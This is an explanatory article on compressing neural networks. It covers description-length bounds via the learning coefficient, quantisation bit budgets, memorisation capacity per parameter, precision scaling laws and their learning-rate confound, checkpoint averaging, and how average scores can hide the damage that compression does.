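A model that predicts data well can also compress it, because likely messages can have short codes. If the model assigns probability p to a message, the code takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The receiver needs the same model to decode the message, so in a two-part code the sender transmits a description of the model, then the data encoded with that model. A more precise description lengthens the first part but can shorten the second.

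Urdshals and colleagues apply this to neural networks. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture in advance, so the first part only has to specify which function the network computes. They count how many more bits the whole message takes than a code based on the true probabilities. For n data points, they prove that some two-part code keeps this excess down to

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

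where λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity.

The proof sorts the functions that the architecture can compute into groups whose members differ by about ε = 1/n, because n data points can't justify finer distinctions. A group that fills a share s of weight space gets a code of length log(1/s), so functions that many weight settings can produce have short descriptions. The share filled by the true function's group shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so its code is about λ log n long.

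With a million data points, log₂ n is about 20. The earlier loss w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1, so the leading term is 20 bits. If w₂ is unused, λ is ½ and the leading term falls to 10 bits. A thousand more unused weights would not change it, and steeper curvature would change only the remainder. The leading term therefore depends on how degenerate the network is, and the number of parameters only sets an upper bound on it.

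The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, which is unrealistic for language models. It proves that a description this short exists, but shorter ones may exist, and the proof doesn't provide a practical way to compress a trained network.

### From descriptions to rounding

For quantisation, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument. Rounding puts the network's d weights on a grid, and each cell of the grid should be no larger than the region where the loss rises by at most ε. Comparing the two volumes gives

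bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

At ε = 0.0001, this is 6.6 bits for w₁² + w₂² and 3.3 bits if w₂ is unused.

However, a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the low-loss region. When w₂ is unused, w₁ still needs 6.6 bits and w₂ needs none, so 3.3 is only the average. A quantiser that gives every weight the same number of bits has to use 6.6 for each. In real networks, the free directions can also combine many weights, and an ordinary grid can't take full advantage of such directions. Matveev and colleagues proposed this mixing of weights to explain the gap between recovery rank and pruning.

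Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from the first 90,000 training steps. They clipped each checkpoint's weights to a range, rounded them to evenly spaced values, and chose the range that gave the lowest loss. They then found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ generally needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with R² of at least 0.98.

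Factorisation gave a similar but looser relationship, and for Pythia-6.9B it levelled off late in training. Removing random attention heads and retraining the models produced loss curves too uneven for a comparison.

The close fit for quantisation is weaker evidence than it looks. The linear fits leave out some checkpoints, and the tolerated rise in loss of 0.5 means 65% more perplexity, although other tolerances gave similar curves. More importantly, both quantities rise during training, so anything else that rises steadily with training would also correlate with the number of values. Plotting the number of values against the training step looks much the same. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the reported line is for the number of values.

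The estimator disturbs the weights slightly and measures how much the loss rises, much as a quantisation test does, so the two would probably agree even if the estimate were far from the true λ. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the estimate reflects how sensitive a network is to small errors in its weights, but much weaker evidence about the theorem. A stronger test would compare equally trained networks with different estimates.

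### How much can one parameter store?

The amount of data a network has memorised sets a firmer limit on compression. If it can reproduce a million random bits, no algorithm can compress it to fewer than a million bits without losing some of that data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model stores by training GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies of up to 10 million people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which together carry 47.6 bits. They calculated how much of this information a model had stored using only its loss on the names and facts. For example, picking one birth city from 200 takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. A model certain of the right city has stored all 7.6 bits, while one that gives it a probability of ½ has stored 6.6.

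When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit. Architecture made little difference at 1,000 exposures, and even models with no MLP blocks stored about 2 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens instead of facts, so there was no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model's predictions could compress a sequence to 100 bits, the model had stored the other 604. They tried datasets of increasing size and recorded the most that each model stored. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the number of bits per weight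 increased storage by only 9%.

The two figures come from experiments that measured different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the higher one as a refinement of the lower. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, but their models also had to learn the sentences around them. Those models could answer questions about the facts after fine-tuning, while a random sequence only has to be recalled word for word.

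The amount of training also differed. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences. A dataset just large enough to fill the capacity of their 6.9-million-parameter model would contain about 36,000 sequences, so the model would see each one about 57,000 times. Morris and colleagues attribute Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure to quantisation, but that figure comes from the loss measured on unquantised models.

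Later estimates vary even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with another family of small transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reported 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its method counts a random sequence only after the model can encode it in fewer than 704 bits. For several smaller models, the estimate on the largest dataset was zero because no sequence fell below that threshold within 16,000 steps.

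The mixture of training data also matters. When seven-eighths of Allen-Zhu and Li's training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the facts were seen 100 times, but by only 1.3 if they were seen 1,000 times. Parameters therefore don't store a fixed number of bits. The measured values are also lower bounds on what each architecture could hold, since better training might store more.

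A network that has memorised random data can't be compressed to fewer bits than that data without losing some of it. Morris and colleagues' 6.9-million-parameter model stored 25.1 million random bits. At 2 bits per weight, it would have room for only 13.7 million, so at least 45% of the memorised data would be lost. Rounding weights can lose information well before this limit. When Allen-Zhu and Li quantised their models with software based on GPTQ, 8-bit weights kept the full 2 bits of facts per parameter, but 4-bit weights kept at most 0.7, although they had room for 2. A better quantiser might keep more.

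A network's capacity also differs from how much it has learned. Li and colleagues' digit classifier, for example, can be described in only about 0.13 bits per parameter. A network that has memorised random data can be compressed far less than one that has learned a simple task.

### Does more training data make quantisation harder?

If a network stores more information as it trains, it may become less tolerant of rounding. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern in language models with 30 million to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. They quantised the trained models with GPTQ and fitted the rise in loss with the formula

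δ = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight. The other letters are positive constants, and a and b turned out to be similar, so δ depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. If a and b were both ½, four times as much data would double the damage, and four times as many parameters would halve it. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor.

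Extra data helps less and less as training goes on, while the loss added by rounding keeps growing. At some point, more training makes the quantised model worse. For example, if doubling the data lowers the original model's loss by 0.03 but raises the loss added by rounding from 0.04 to 0.08, the quantised model's loss rises by 0.01.

*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes a similar result by Ouyang and others, in which larger or less thoroughly trained models tolerated low-bit rounding better.

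Kumar and colleagues also found that a model trained with rounded weights behaves like a smaller one, with N(1 − e^(−P/g)) parameters, where P is the number of bits per weight and g is another fitted constant. If g were 2, training with 4-bit weights would be like losing 14% of the parameters. Later work keeps this idea but changes the formula. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) proposes a simpler law that fits quantisation considerably better, and notes that Sun and others found Kumar and colleagues' law a poor fit for floating-point formats. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a related law, in which extra bits bring diminishing returns, to models with 0.8 billion to 3.9 billion parameters.

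In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) present the main challenge to the result for quantisation after training. They argue that most of the effect comes from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually lower this rate towards the end of training, so a model that has seen more data has often also spent more time at a low learning rate.

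Researchers quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six public training efforts, covering models with up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. One was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the error from 4-bit quantisation hardly changed during this phase, even though the model reached more than three times as many tokens per parameter as any in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. The error rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

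In a controlled experiment, they trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate after different amounts of data, from roughly 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The quantisation error was similar at the end of all the runs. They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the error again grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate followed by a short decline, it didn't grow in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter one. Some effect of data may remain, but it is much smaller than the original formula suggests.

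Curvature is a possible explanation, because the same rounding error raises the loss more where the loss curves more steeply. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of curvature, stayed fairly steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the rate fell. In models trained at smaller learning rates, quantisation moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis because they measured curvature but didn't control it separately.

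One alternative to lowering the learning rate is to average the weights of several recent checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, averaging gave a higher loss than lowering the rate at full precision, but a lower loss after 3-bit quantisation.

The best way to average checkpoints before quantization depends on how coarsely the weights will be rounded. According to *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), averaging cancels random differences between checkpoints but also brings back older, less trained weights. If those differences are independent, an equal average of five checkpoints keeps 20% of the noise variance, but its checkpoints are on average two saves old. Giving them shares of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, newest first, reduces the average age to 1.33 saves but keeps 24% of the variance.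 The paper's theory predicts that reducing noise matters more when rounding is coarse, while using newer weights matters more when it is fine. On OPT-125M, the ranking of equal and gradually declining shares did reverse between 4 bits and 2 bits. The experiments go up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the best choice for much larger models remains uncertain.

### What average scores hide

Compression can make a network much worse at something uncommon while barely changing its average loss or accuracy. Suppose a test set is 99% English text and 1% Welsh. If compression raises the loss by 0.01 on English and by 1 on Welsh, the average rises by only 0.02, although perplexity on Welsh nearly triples. In 2019, Hooker and others reported similar damage in image classifiers, where compression harmed rare classes and unusual examples first.

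Compression can also change a model's answers without changing its accuracy, if as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In 2024, Dutta and others found changes in both directions in compressed language models. When two candidate answers score almost equally, a small error in the output scores can be enough to change which one the model gives.

Some of this change may be no worse than the variation between training runs with different seeds. But a company that has tested the original network for a particular use can't assume the results apply to the compressed one. It would have to compare the two networks' answers one by one, and could use the disagreement between separately trained networks as a baseline.

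How much quantisation damages a model also depends on its most recent training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each later stage of its training and measured its loss and its average score on 12 benchmarks. Training on long texts reduced the damage, while training on general reasoning greatly increased it. Fine-tuning on worked examples and then on preferred answers reduced it again. They divided the drop in accuracy by the original model's error rate, so a fall from 70% to 64% counts as 20% (6 points out of 30). These averages can't show whether the quantised model still handles long documents, or which kinds of reasoning got worse.

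The layer-pruning results described earlier are more direct evidence that compression can damage written reasoning. Compression can also alter behaviour that a model learned in safety training.

A weight is therefore redundant only relative to a test and a tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues point out that limits based on a language model's general training loss may be too strict for someone who needs only a few of its abilities, since much of its capacity may hold memorised text that those abilities don't use. A test that covers only a few abilities can also make a weight look redundant when other abilities depend on it. For example, if a group of weights stores an obscure poet's birthday, deleting them would remove that fact without lowering the model's score on an arithmetic test.
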